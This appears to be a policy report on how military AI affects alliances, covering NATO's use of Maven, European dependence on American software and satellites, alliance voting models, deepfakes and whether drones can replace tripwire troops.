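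To remedy that problem, ECFR wants NATO to let every member government read the source code of shared systems and to put an independent multinational body in charge of certifying and distributing updates. It cites the Government Reference Architecture, an American program for operating drones, as a warning. The program is officially open source, but the US Air Force manages the updates, and European manufacturers told ECFR that they could not see substantial parts of the code. Washington has little reason to accept a multinational body, since it would give up control of software that it paid for. ECFR's fallback is for the EU and its closest partners to build their own system, which it admits would be expensive.

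### American and European rules for military AI

The two sides also increasingly disagree about how to use the software. NATO's 2021 AI strategy committed all its members to principles including that people should be able to trace how a system reached its answer and switch it off if it misbehaves. In *Europeanising NATO*, the International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian think tank, says European governments assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep meeting these principles. It argues that the second Trump administration has since discarded many of the concerns behind the strategy in order to compete with China. A presidential memorandum now calls for the armed forces to adopt the most advanced AI faster, and the Pentagon's AI strategy puts speed ahead of regulation.

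The disagreement also shows in diplomacy. At a summit on responsible military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present signed a declaration of principles. The United States, which had endorsed the results of the two earlier summits, did not sign.

An ally could own an American weapon that its own rules forbid it to use, or fight beside Americans who approve targets after fewer checks. Cole and Wilkinson mention a strike on a school in Iran in which an American algorithm reportedly chose the target from out-of-date data and no human caught the mistake. If something similar happened in a NATO operation planned on Maven, every government taking part would share the blame. Some allies might then cut off the guarantor by withdrawing their officers or data.

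In practice the gap may be narrower than it appears from the documents. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, and Poland and Britain have bought the same software the Pentagon uses. The Estonian think tank itself wants Europe to deploy military AI faster and to be able to do so without the United States, especially with the most advanced models.

### When the supplier quarrels with its own government

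Those models come from a few companies, and in 2026 one of them, Anthropic, had a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. According to the International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not kept up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a full picture of anyone's life. He also said that the best current systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons.

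The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars it from defence work. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and in October the company asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's power to influence its own models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In August a California court had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

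No ally is publicly known to have lost a system because of this dispute, but one could. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon's version of Maven was using Claude in the war with Iran. If Washington orders a model removed from a platform that allies share, the supplier has to replace it, and the allies then have to test the replacement or pay for a separate version. They would not be parties to the court case and might get little notice. A company that objects to how its own government uses a model could also object to how an ally uses it, and an ally has less power to argue than that government does.

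The American government's case against Anthropic closely resembles the European case against relying on American suppliers. In both, an armed force worries that someone outside its chain of command can alter the software it fights with. Washington removed the supplier, which it could do because it had other American companies to turn to. No European government has domestic alternatives of the same quality.

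### The case for borrowing anyway

Shared software can improve an ally's forces quickly and at low cost. NATO's older data network, Link 16, dates from a time when computers were weak, so each radar sends only the echoes it identifies as real targets and discards the rest as clutter. ECFR explains that newer systems, such as Ukraine's Delta, combine the raw echoes from many sensors and find targets that no single sensor could confirm.

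Suppose a radar picks up a small drone in 60 per cent of its sweeps, but shows a false echo at any given spot in 10 per cent. An echo is then six times as likely if a drone is there as if there isn't, but that is too little evidence to act on when most of the sky is empty. If three radars show an echo at the same spot, and their errors are unrelated, that result is 216 times as likely if a drone is there. By combining the radars' data, the ally gets a much better air defence without buying another radar. It could get the same benefit from European software, but only after the Europeans agreed on one system.

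Sharing a system may also discourage the guarantor from cutting it off. NATO's top commander in Europe, General Alexus Grynkewich, is an American who relies on Maven and has said he has yet to find anything as flexible for combining different kinds of data. If Washington disabled NATO's Maven, it would deprive him of that tool and endanger the American troops under his command. Starshield offered Ukraine no such protection, because only Ukrainians used the terminals there. An ally worried about a cut-off should therefore prefer systems that Americans use alongside it.

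The United States Studies Centre in Sydney adds that deeper cooperation on AI and other technology would let Britain show Washington how valuable a trusted ally is. In the model, this raises V, the ally's worth to the guarantor. Britain and Australia have long followed this policy, and it gives them access that others lack. But it works best on a president who takes such benefits into account, and the United States cut off Ukraine in 2025 even though its own forces had much to learn from Ukraine's experience.

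The guarantor's control could make the guarantee stronger, because Washington will promise more readily to defend an ally if it knows it can withhold the data the ally's missiles need. Removing that control would ease the ally's fear of abandonment but increase the guarantor's fear of entrapment, which is Snyder's dilemma again. This argument is a serious one for South Korea, but the Europeans may see little value in it, since they have no plans to strike Russia first.

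*AI and Allied Defence*, a paper from the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC, warns that the greatest danger is for NATO and the EU to drift apart without a plan, leaving their forces unready in a crisis. If a country gave up Maven before its replacement worked, Russia would know that the country was weaker until then.

How much risk an ally should accept depends on how good its alternative is. Take Germany's estimate that a European system could do 80 per cent of what it needs. Suppose the American system does 100 per cent while connected, but only 20 per cent after a cut, and let q be the chance of a cut during a war. The American system then does better on average if

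100(1 − q) + 20q > 80,

that is, if q is below 25 per cent. If the European system could do only 50 per cent, the American one would be the better choice until q reached 62.5 per cent.

The average obscures the main difficulty, which is that q depends on whether the United States joins the war. The United States would be unlikely to cut off an ally while its own troops were fighting beside it, so q is close to zero in any war that it joins. In a war that it decided to sit out, q could be very high. The borrowed system would work well when the ally had American forces to help it, but might fail when the ally was alone. An ally that wants insurance against abandonment should therefore give much more weight to wars it would fight alone than an average does, and may reasonably choose the weaker system.

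An ally could also run the guarantor's system and its replacement together for a while, if it can afford to pay for both and can train its officers on both. Software is easier to replace than data. Germany hopes to have usable software within a year, but a European targeting platform would still need satellites to locate Russian launchers.

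## Deciding together when machines shorten the time

Allies with good satellites and software they trust still have to agree on what to do. NATO acts only when all 32 members consent. The United States and South Korea need only two governments to agree, yet they have argued for years about when South Korea should take wartime command. AI speeds up much of the work that leads to a decision but does little to help allies agree, and an enemy with similar tools may leave them less time to do so.

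### From warning to response

If satellites photographed Russian brigades leaving their bases near the Baltic states, analysts would have to notice the movement, work out what it meant and decide which allies could see the evidence. Ambassadors at NATO would then consult their capitals, where ministers might want to see the evidence themselves. Meanwhile, military staffs would draw up options. If every government agreed, NATO's commander would get authority to act, and his headquarters would match forces to targets.

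AI saves time mostly at the two ends of this sequence. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. ExecutiveGov reports that in a US Air Force trial that included operators from allied countries, software produced several workable battle plans in seconds, while the usual methods took minutes. Neither figure includes the time governments need to agree. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* (2026) likewise argues that a lack of sensors is not NATO's core problem on its eastern flank.

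NATO has lost decision time before. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) describes how, until 1978, analysts thought the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an invasion, which gave NATO's leaders a week to choose a response. Soviet modernization then cut the preparation time to 14 days and NATO's decision time to four. In response, NATO gave its senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures without waiting for governments, improved its communications, and held more alert exercises.

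Invented figures can illustrate what AI might do to those four days, or 96 hours. If staff work and consultation take 48 hours each, the allies finish just in time. Software that cuts the staff work to four hours gives them almost two extra days to consult. But if AI also lets the enemy prepare twice as fast, the allies have only 48 hours for work that now takes 52. Better software could save at most the four hours still spent on staff work, and any further savings would have to come from consultation.

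Allies could consult less by letting commanders act alone, as NATO considered doing with missile defence, because an incoming missile leaves no time to call ministers. Governments can accept this fairly easily for interceptors, which destroy only missiles, but would find it much harder to let a commander strike launchers inside Russia. Lin-Greenberg thinks such delegation may be necessary, but warns that junior commanders might use force in ways their governments did not want, and that an enemy would have more people it could try to deceive.

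### Lin-Greenberg's obstacles, six years on

Lin-Greenberg expected AI to cause five difficulties for alliances, including speed and unequal capability. In NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, many members had few precision weapons and little training with them, so a handful of allies carried out most of the campaign. Lin-Greenberg thought AI could divide allies in the same way, and that those with it might complain that the others were not contributing enough.

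The Estonian think tank ICDS finds that NATO's European members have adopted military AI unevenly and that the United States dominates both its military use and the industry. But NATO has reduced the gap in its own headquarters by buying one system for everybody. It announced in August 2026 that the system, Maven, had reached full operational capability, and about 550 people have used it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that in November, with OpenAI's help, NATO staff built AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, during an exercise. An officer from a country with no military AI can now use the same system as an American officer, though that country's army is no better equipped.

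Lin-Greenberg also thought public opinion might discourage some allies from adopting military AI. In a survey he cites, 74 per cent of South Koreans and 72 per cent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. So far this opposition has not stopped the South Korean or German government from pursuing software that recommends targets, perhaps because a person still approves the targets.

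Allies usually share finished intelligence reports, which leave out how the information was obtained, but AI needs the raw images and signals, which can reveal exactly what a country's sensors can and cannot detect. Governments also worry about what an ally will do with the material. Turkey may have used intelligence meant for the fight against Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces in Syria. In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, said members still relied on exceptions and workarounds to share even commercial data (Wentling, 2026, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*). In an exercise described in RUSI's *Cloud Interoperability Between Allies During Crisis*, participants had to plan shared computing for an alliance that feared an invasion in a year. Most groups started with security requirements and then debated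 standards.

Lin-Greenberg suggests a partial remedy called secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties run a calculation on their combined data without showing it to one another. Allies could use it to search all their images for launchers while each kept its originals secret. This would protect the sensors but not stop a member from using the resulting list of targets for its own purposes.

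His fourth difficulty was that people often cannot tell how an AI system reached its answer. Allies who trust such systems to different degrees may react differently to the same alert. In a 2018 survey, 13 per cent of Japanese, 17 per cent of South Koreans, 25 per cent of Americans and 43 per cent of Turks said they trusted AI. Public opinion in 2018 is weak evidence of how a defence minister would treat a particular warning today, and no alliance is publicly known to have split over one. But *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the American think tank IAPS, also finds that the recommendations of such software are hard to check under time pressure. Allies may be able to send an aircraft to look at a suspicious convoy again if they have four days to decide, but may not if they have only an hour.

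The fifth difficulty, deception, depends partly on how an alliance combines its members' judgments.

### Coalition software and coalition politics

*Coalition Operations* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how real coalitions use decision-support systems for four tasks: keeping a common picture of the battlefield, choosing targets together, deciding which secrets to share, and translating. Most of its examples come from Maven.

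The problems CSET describes are mostly old. Coalition staffs work under conflicting secrecy rules on networks that cannot exchange data. Language barriers have contributed to near-fatal incidents in the field. Staffs track national caveats, the limits each government puts on what its forces may do, in what CSET calls "enormous spreadsheets". For decades, NATO has also had secure radios that could not communicate with foreign models and fuel nozzles that did not fit other members' equipment, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

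Software is well suited to checking caveats. A planner who wants to bomb a bridge may have aircraft from six countries, some of which forbid attacks on bridges, attacks at night, or flights over a certain border. A program can check every plan against every caveat as the planner draws it up. It can also check each secret image against the rules on which countries may see it. Palantir lists machine-assisted disclosure among Maven's basic functions, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. An official in charge of NATO's version told an audience at AFCEA, an association for military communications, that his team had connected 15 other systems to it in less than a year, and that NATO's version controlled access by each user's identity and need to know.

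CSET concludes that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic. Its best evidence is how long officials take to certify software as safe for secret networks. Certification can take 18 months on American networks, but NATO's Maven got its first approval in six months and full approval in a year. The American and NATO software was much the same, so the difference probably came from how much NATO's leaders wanted it.

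Political obstacles can still be harder to remove than technical ones, and some exist for good reasons. During the Vietnam War, the United States held back intelligence from South Vietnam because it feared that communist sympathizers there would pass it on. A faster disclosure tool would have applied that rule more quickly without giving South Vietnam any more information. CSET adds that doubts about American suppliers and American support are pushing allies to seek "sovereign AI", which may make their systems harder to combine. Better software would not have helped much in November either, when Poland wanted to shoot down Russian missiles over Ukraine. NATO's members knew where the missiles had landed but could not agree on how much risk to take.

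### Whose rules does a shared weapon follow?

Some decisions must be made too fast for allies to consult each other, so governments have to set rules for them beforehand, and those rules differ between allies. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, raises this problem in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026). NATO has worked hard to let its members' autonomous systems operate together. One country's radar might find a target, a second country's network might pass on its location, and a third country's drone might attack it, all within seconds. The first country may require a person to authorize every attack, while the second lets machines attack freely inside an agreed area. The third may regard the attack as ordinary self-defence needing no special permission. Oktenli asks whose rule applies, and who is responsible for the attack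 if the allies disagree.

Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons that work entirely without human control, but American policy allows them, subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that official guidance describes as deliberately flexible. The two countries also use different terms, because the United States rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which NATO's expert groups have used. No rule determines whether responsibility for an attack would fall on the country that owned the drone, the country whose sensor found the target, or the commander who set up the network.

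Oktenli grants that this is not yet a live crisis, but allies are already testing the equipment. In February 2026 more than 200 people from Australia, Britain and the United States tested about 30 autonomous systems off Australia's east coast, including an attack drone that made a live strike. In earlier exercises the three navies had controlled one another's autonomous craft. *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026), also by Oktenli, argues that if an ally's autonomous weapon fires on a Chinese ship, the United States, as the ally's nuclear guarantor, may be drawn into an escalation it did not choose and was not consulted about. This is the entrapment Snyder described, but it could happen in seconds. A cautious ally runs the opposite risk of learning afterwards that it took part in an attack its own rules forbade.

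Oktenli proposes that every country declare its threshold in a form that computers can read. A shared system would then follow the strictest threshold that any participant had declared and record which one it applied. Participants would practise handling such disagreements in exercises. Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* gives examples of possible levels: the system may only intercept incoming weapons, may attack under human supervision, or may start attacks itself within agreed rules. Oktenli wants to map these differences because he thinks it is politically impossible to abolish them (*Who Fires The Shot?*, 2026). He would also give allied forces a common way to halt any autonomous system, whoever owns it, and add autonomy to the regular talks on extended deterrence, such as those for which Washington and Tokyo agreed guidelines in December 2024.

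The halting procedure seems useful whatever else the allies decide. The strictest-threshold rule has more serious weaknesses. It works best for attacks that can wait. If a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears six kilometres from a ship, the crew has 20 seconds to respond. If a rule requires a person to confirm the target and confirmation takes 30 seconds, the crew may be killed before they can fire. The allies could exempt self-defence, but they disagree about what counts as self-defence.

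Published thresholds would also help the enemy. Oktenli warns that an enemy can learn the allies' rules by provoking them and watching which systems respond. Publishing the rules would make this probing unnecessary. The allies could keep the rules secret, but Oktenli also wants them to be clear enough to deter, and a rule cannot deter an enemy that has never seen it.

Governments may not want to be so precise either. The American standard is deliberately flexible, and replacing "appropriate" with a number would remove that flexibility. A government might declare a strict threshold to satisfy its parliament and then override it in a war. Thresholds also change with elections, and the German coalition that signed the 2021 agreement has since left office. The remedy also covers only machines that attack by themselves, while most military AI recommends targets to people. IAPS notes that such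 software has largely escaped scrutiny because officials presume that it preserves human judgment. Two allied officers could both satisfy a rule requiring human approval even if one studied each target for ten minutes and the other for ten seconds.

### How many votes should a response need?

Deciding whether to go to war takes longer than deciding whether to fire at one target, but it raises a similar question about how many governments have to agree. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) treats an alliance as a kind of alarm, which should sound when there is a fire and only then. A good alliance retaliates when someone has attacked it, but not because of an accident or a mistake about who was responsible.

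In the model, each member i votes to retaliate with probability pᵢ if the attack is real and qᵢ if it is not. Its vote has weight wᵢ, and the alliance retaliates if the weights of the votes in favour add up to at least a threshold τ. R is the probability that the alliance retaliates against a real attack, and F is the probability that it retaliates by mistake. R replaces c, the credibility of the guarantee in the simple model. The higher R is, the larger the prize an enemy needs before it attacks.

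To compare voting rules, Aambø uses Youden's J, a measure borrowed from medical testing:

J = R − F.

A rule that always responds correctly scores 1, and a rule no better than chance scores 0.

Aambø tried seven ways of distributing votes among four members, under 14 sets of assumptions about how good their judgment was. The best were equal votes and a scheme that gave two members somewhat larger votes than the other two. J averaged about 0.8 with equal votes, but only 0.57 when one member decided alone. The best threshold was usually two votes of four. Aambø calls this majority rule, although the paper defines a majority as more than half. Excluding the one set of assumptions in which the members were almost guessing, a threshold of two votes gave a 92 per cent chance of retaliating against a real attack and a 12 per cent chance of retaliating by mistake. An enemy would then attack only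 if it stood to gain about 11.5 times as much as it could lose.

The paper compares the one-member scheme to NATO's present nuclear arrangement, in which the country that owns the weapons controls them. The comparison is weaker evidence against that arrangement than it appears, because the same member always decides alone, and in three of the 14 sets it has the worst judgment of the four, whereas the United States usually has the best intelligence in NATO. In another set, the lone member recognizes 85 per cent of attacks with 5 per cent false alarms, while the others do much worse, down to 40 per cent of attacks with 30 per cent false alarms. In that set the lone member scores 0.80, and the best equal-vote rule scores 0.75. Adding allies' votes improves the decision only if the allies can tell real attacks from false alarms nearly as well as the guarantor, so unequal capability weakens their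 case for a share in the decision.

In a simpler case, four allies each independently recognize a real attack 80 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. If the threshold for responding is two votes, the chance of responding to a real attack is 1 − 0.2⁴ − 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³, or about 97 per cent. The same calculation with the false-alarm rate gives about a 5 per cent chance of responding by mistake.

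| Votes required | Response to a real attack | Response by mistake | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 34% | 0.65 |
| Two | 97% | 5% | 0.92 |
| Three | 82% | 0.4% | 0.82 |
| Four | 41% | 0.01% | 0.41 |

Requiring two votes gives the best J, but J treats a missed attack and a mistaken response as equally bad and doesn't account for how rare attacks are. If only 5 of every 100 alarming incidents are real attacks, an alliance that requires two votes will respond to 4.9 of the real attacks and about 5 of the false alarms, so about half of its responses will be mistakes. If it requires three votes, it will respond to 4.1 real attacks and 0.35 false alarms. Two votes are then the better rule only if missing an attack is at least six times as bad as responding by mistake. That might be true if the response is to put troops on alert, but hardly if it is to fire nuclear weapons.

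Under unanimity, NATO's own rule, the table shows only a 41 per cent chance of retaliation. That is still about eight times the 5 per cent Healey thought necessary to deter the Russians, but far below the 95 per cent he thought necessary to reassure the Europeans, which only the one-vote and two-vote rules provide. An alliance that wants to avoid a mistaken nuclear war can therefore require more votes and still deter a large attack, but doing so will worry its own members.

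The model assumes that allies vote honestly and make their mistakes independently, though Aambø calls such independence highly unlikely in a real alliance. It also combines a government's ability to recognize an attack with its willingness to fight over one. Because no alliance today jointly owns nuclear weapons and votes on using them, the model fits a possible future European force better than the American guarantee.

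### When every ally uses the same model

AI could make that assumption much less realistic. If all four allies rely on one AI model, and it has the same error rates as each of them had, they will all vote the same way. The alliance then has an 80 per cent chance of responding to a real attack and a 10 per cent chance of responding by mistake. J is therefore 0.70, the same as for a single ally, whether the alliance requires one vote or four.

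A shared model would affect unanimous decisions most. It would lead all the allies to believe one false alarm in ten, compared with one in 10,000 if they judged independently. They would also agree on a real attack twice as often, so shared software would make consensus easier to reach while removing most of its protection against false alarms. A minister might be reassured to see 31 other governments reach the same conclusion, even though they had all relied on the same system.

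Real allies would fall between the two extremes. If they all followed the software half the time and judged independently the other half, J under the two-vote rule would be 0.81, halfway between 0.70 and 0.92.

NATO may be moving towards the shared model. Lynch reasonably wants members and companies to use one common AI model and interface, because officers who receive an AI-generated report now have to ask whose model produced it and what data and assumptions it relied on. But Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that shared models reduce the variety of thinking that lets people notice what the models miss, a danger they call "algorithmic monoculture".

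An enemy could also cause a shared error deliberately. Lin-Greenberg describes data poisoning, in which someone slips false examples into the data a model learns from. In one experiment, researchers used it to make software mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. If allies pool their training data, an enemy can attack whichever member guards its data worst, and the error will spread to everyone.

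A rival European system could therefore give the allies a second check on warnings of attack, a benefit that arguments about supplier control tend to overlook. If NATO's Maven and France's Arcadia each recognized 80 per cent of attacks, had a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent and erred independently, an alliance that responded only when both raised the alarm would have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent but miss 36 per cent of attacks. If it responded to either, it would catch 96 per cent of attacks but have a false-alarm rate of 19 per cent. The allies could reasonably use the looser rule for sending troops to their positions and the stricter one for opening fire. But two programs that read the same American satellite images would share many errors, so the second system would also need its own sensors.

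An easier safeguard is to have national analysts record their own judgment before they see the software's, though this takes time that AI was supposed to save.

### Forgeries meant to divide allies

Lin-Greenberg's last concern was that enemies would use AI to forge evidence. A deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person's face or voice, might show a president disparaging an ally or give troops a false order. His example of a successful deepfake was a 2019 fraud in which criminals cloned an energy executive's voice and got an employee to send them hundreds of thousands of dollars. When he wrote, he had no example of one deceiving an alliance.

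People forged evidence against alliances long before AI. In 1982 a forged letter surfaced in western Europe in which Alexander Haig, a former NATO commander, appeared to discuss using nuclear weapons first. It played on allies' fear of entrapment, and American officials blamed the Soviet Union. In April 2020 someone played on the fear of abandonment by circulating a letter, falsely attributed to NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, about withdrawing the alliance's troops from Lithuania. Neither letter is known to have changed a government's policy.

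The forgery with the largest known consequences did not need AI either. In May 2017 hackers posted invented remarks by Qatar's emir, including praise for Iran, on the website of the country's state news agency. Qatar disowned the remarks within hours, but Saudi and Emirati media kept reporting them. Less than two weeks later Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar. All five countries were security partners of the United States. They had been quarrelling for years, so the forgery was probably more of a pretext than a cause.

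Impostors have since used AI against officials who deal with allies and partners. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who appeared to be Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious and ended the call after the caller pressed him on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. In the summer of 2025 someone imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing in messages to three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. American officials said the attempt had failed and was not very sophisticated.

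Genuine material can do more harm than a fake. In March 2024 Russian media published a recording of German air force officers discussing how Ukraine might use Germany's Taurus cruise missiles. One officer mentioned British personnel in Ukraine, which embarrassed the German government in its relations with Britain. The government confirmed that the recording was real, so it could not dismiss the leak as a deepfake.

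None of these cases shows AI-made evidence changing an alliance's decision in a military crisis. But the targets mostly had time to check the evidence, and they would have less time during an attack. Atlantic Council research found that people remain the most vulnerable part of a military AI system because enemies can already trick them with false messages. It also found that shorter deadlines can impair their judgment further.

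The voting example shows why requiring unanimity gives an adversary more reason to try to divide the allies. Suppose a forged video makes one of the four allies so doubtful that its chance of recognizing a real attack falls from 80 to 40 per cent. If all four have to agree, the chance of a response is halved, from 41 to 20 per cent. If two votes are enough, it falls only from 97 to 93 per cent. Under unanimity, the forger has to fool only one government, and can choose the one that is most divided at home.

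If a member blocked NATO's consensus, the United States could still act legally under the treaty, which lets each member decide for itself how to help an ally under attack. But American aircraft might need to fly from bases in the country that had believed the video.

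## What reassures an ally, and whether machines can do it

American bases give aircraft a place to fly from and put troops in the host country. The troops add fighting power, so an attack is more likely to fail. An attacker would probably also have to kill some of them, and a president would find it hard to stay out of a war that began with American deaths.

Schelling made the second reason famous in 1966. He asked what 7,000 American troops could do in West Berlin, surrounded by the Soviet army, and answered: "Bluntly, they can die." Strategists call such a force a tripwire. It is too small to change the local balance, but an attack on it is supposed to bring in the guarantor. In the simple model, a tripwire raises R, the damage to the guarantor's reputation if it stays out, because a president who ignored the dead soldiers would look weak at home and abroad. A larger force also helps the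 ally win, even if Press is right that reputation hardly matters.

Drones and ground robots can supply fighting power, but people don't mourn them when they are destroyed. Whether an ally should mind exchanging soldiers for machines therefore depends on whether it was reassured by the soldiers' fighting power or by the expectation that their deaths would be mourned.

### Do tripwires work?

The political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast think strategists have exaggerated the effect. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) they give examples of American deaths that did not lead to a larger war. The United States eventually withdrew its peacekeepers after losing men in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993. By the end of October 1941, German submarines had attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, yet President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15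 per cent.

They also argue that an attacker may risk angering the guarantor if it can win quickly. Once the attacker has overrun the tripwire and dug in, the guarantor must either fight a long war to retake the territory or accept the loss. In a 2016 RAND Corporation war game, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours.

Reiter and Poast's historical cases are less conclusive. Soviet and East German archives show no plan to invade West Berlin, so they conclude that the garrison there had nothing to deter. But Soviet leaders may never have discussed an invasion because they expected it to mean war with the United States. In Korea, Reiter and Poast contrast 1949, when a substantial American force was present and the North did not invade, with 1950, when only a small force remained and the North invaded. But much else had changed by then, including the communist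 victory in China and the first Soviet nuclear test. The attackers also misjudged how the United States would respond, since it did fight in 1950.

Surveys can test part of the theory. In one by Michael Tomz, people who read that 20 Americans had died in the first fighting disapproved more of a president who threatened an invader and then backed down. But his scenario did not involve troops stationed abroad as a tripwire. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested that situation on Americans in *The tripwire effect* (2023), using short written scenarios and comparisons in which several details varied at once. Reiter and Poast describe the effects Musgrave and Ward found as "contextually restricted, substantively limited, or non-existent". Ward has since reported that officials at a Cambridge workshop on the Baltic states were sceptical of tripwires too.

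Reading about 20 deaths affects people less than watching the funerals, and presidents don't poll the public before going to war. Even a small effect could be useful, because by Healey's standard a tripwire that probably wouldn't work might still deter Russia, though it would do little to reassure Estonia.

### What allies find reassuring

*Trivial Tripwires?* (2022), by Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg, treats reassurance as depending on both the guarantor's resolve to fight and its capability to win. They compared four kinds of military support: tripwires, fighting forces large enough to matter in a war, brief demonstrations such as a bomber flight, and forces kept offshore. Relying largely on surveys of defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe, they found that fighting forces, such as a permanent base or a large ground deployment, reassured countries most.

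That result supports both reasons for stationing troops, since a large force has more firepower and more soldiers who could die. It doesn't show which reason matters more. Uncrewed forces would most resemble the offshore forces, which can be powerful while putting few people within easy reach of the enemy.

The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro, in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, doubts that the findings apply to Asia. She argues that a force of any size is a tripwire if it is in danger, and that its capability depends on what the enemy has. Brief operations near China can also be dangerous, so they may show more resolve than the article assumes. Her first point also applies to machines. A hundred technicians servicing drones 20 kilometres from the Russian border might be a better tripwire than a thousand soldiers in western Poland.

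Ordinary citizens and experts want different things. *Credibility in crises* (Sukin and Lanoszka, 2024) reports an experiment run in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania in March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Participants evaluated four American responses to a crisis: military deployments, summit meetings, economic sanctions and public promises to defend allies. They preferred sanctions and public promises, partly because these carried less risk of escalation. Scholars usually dismiss such promises as mere talk.

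*Winning Hearts and Minds?*, a later study by Sukin and colleagues, reports a similar pattern across 24 countries, where people were reassured by America's decision not to fight in Ukraine. The study had a sample of 27,250, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *How did the U.S. reassure the public during the Russo-Ukrainian war?*, but it was observational, so it is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. Ukraine was also not an ally, so an Estonian could approve of American restraint there and still expect American troops to fight for Estonia.

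The gap between experts and citizens probably reflects the two fears Snyder described. Defence officials worry about abandonment and want tanks, while citizens may worry more about entrapment at a frightening time. Even in peacetime, troops do not always make citizens feel protected. In a dissertation on foreign deployments, Sorg found that they made people less inclined to think their country needed more defence, but did not necessarily make them feel more protected.

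If fear of escalation drives public opinion, people might welcome a force of machines that can defend them without committing anyone to a larger war. This possible advantage is missing from the debate over tripwires.

### Robots on NATO's eastern border

NATO is already planning to use machines in place of soldiers. Its Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative includes an "autonomous zone" along the border where only uncrewed systems would operate. Linked sensors, drones and long-range weapons would find and attack invading Russian forces at the start of a war. Brigadier General Chris Gent of NATO's land command described it as "machines taking the risk and absorbing that risk for you" (Ruitenberg, 2026, *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around 'autonomous zone'*). The first counter-drone part is due to begin working in 2027 (Adamowski, 2026, *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank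 deterrence initiative next year*).

However, NATO is keeping soldiers on its eastern flank. It still has nine multinational battlegroups there, and the machines would fight in front of them. CSIS's *Drone Substitutes*, an American proposal, goes further by suggesting new drone formations, some of them in the reserves, to help a smaller US Army support its allies.

The case against relying on machines to reassure an ally is that losing them does not commit the great power to fight. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he had been told might kill 150 people, saying this would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That December a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. Trump ordered air strikes on the militia he held responsible and, a week after the contractor's death, had the Iranian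 general Qassem Soleimani killed. Other things had happened between the loss of the drone and Soleimani's killing, including an attack on the American embassy in Baghdad, but the contrast is still striking. When a Russian fighter brought down an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, the United States protested and continued its drone flights.

War games support the same conclusion. In one set, national security professionals showed more restraint when the enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down an aircraft with people in it. That restraint is good for crisis stability, but it also makes a drone a poor tripwire.

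Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg (2018), in *Rethinking Reassurance*, argue the opposite, that a reluctant president might be more willing to leave armed drones and ships with air defences in place because they put fewer Americans in danger. They wrote during Trump's first term, when allies had reason to fear that a president would pull out a small force in a crisis or ignore its losses. Former senior officials from the Baltic states told them that they wanted advanced weapons as well as Americans with "skin in the game", and one Estonian said that such weapons made tripwire forces more effective. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg still considered a permanent American base the ideal signal.

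Amy Zegart's *Cheap fights, credible threats* gives some support to the idea that machines can reassure an ally. Theorists had assumed that a threat is convincing when it is expensive to carry out, but the 259 foreign military officers Zegart surveyed found such threats less credible than the theorists had assumed. Drones can also sustain a long campaign and make precise punishment more certain. Zegart studied threats meant to coerce an enemy, though, and an officer who finds a drone threatening will not necessarily be reassured by an ally's drone.

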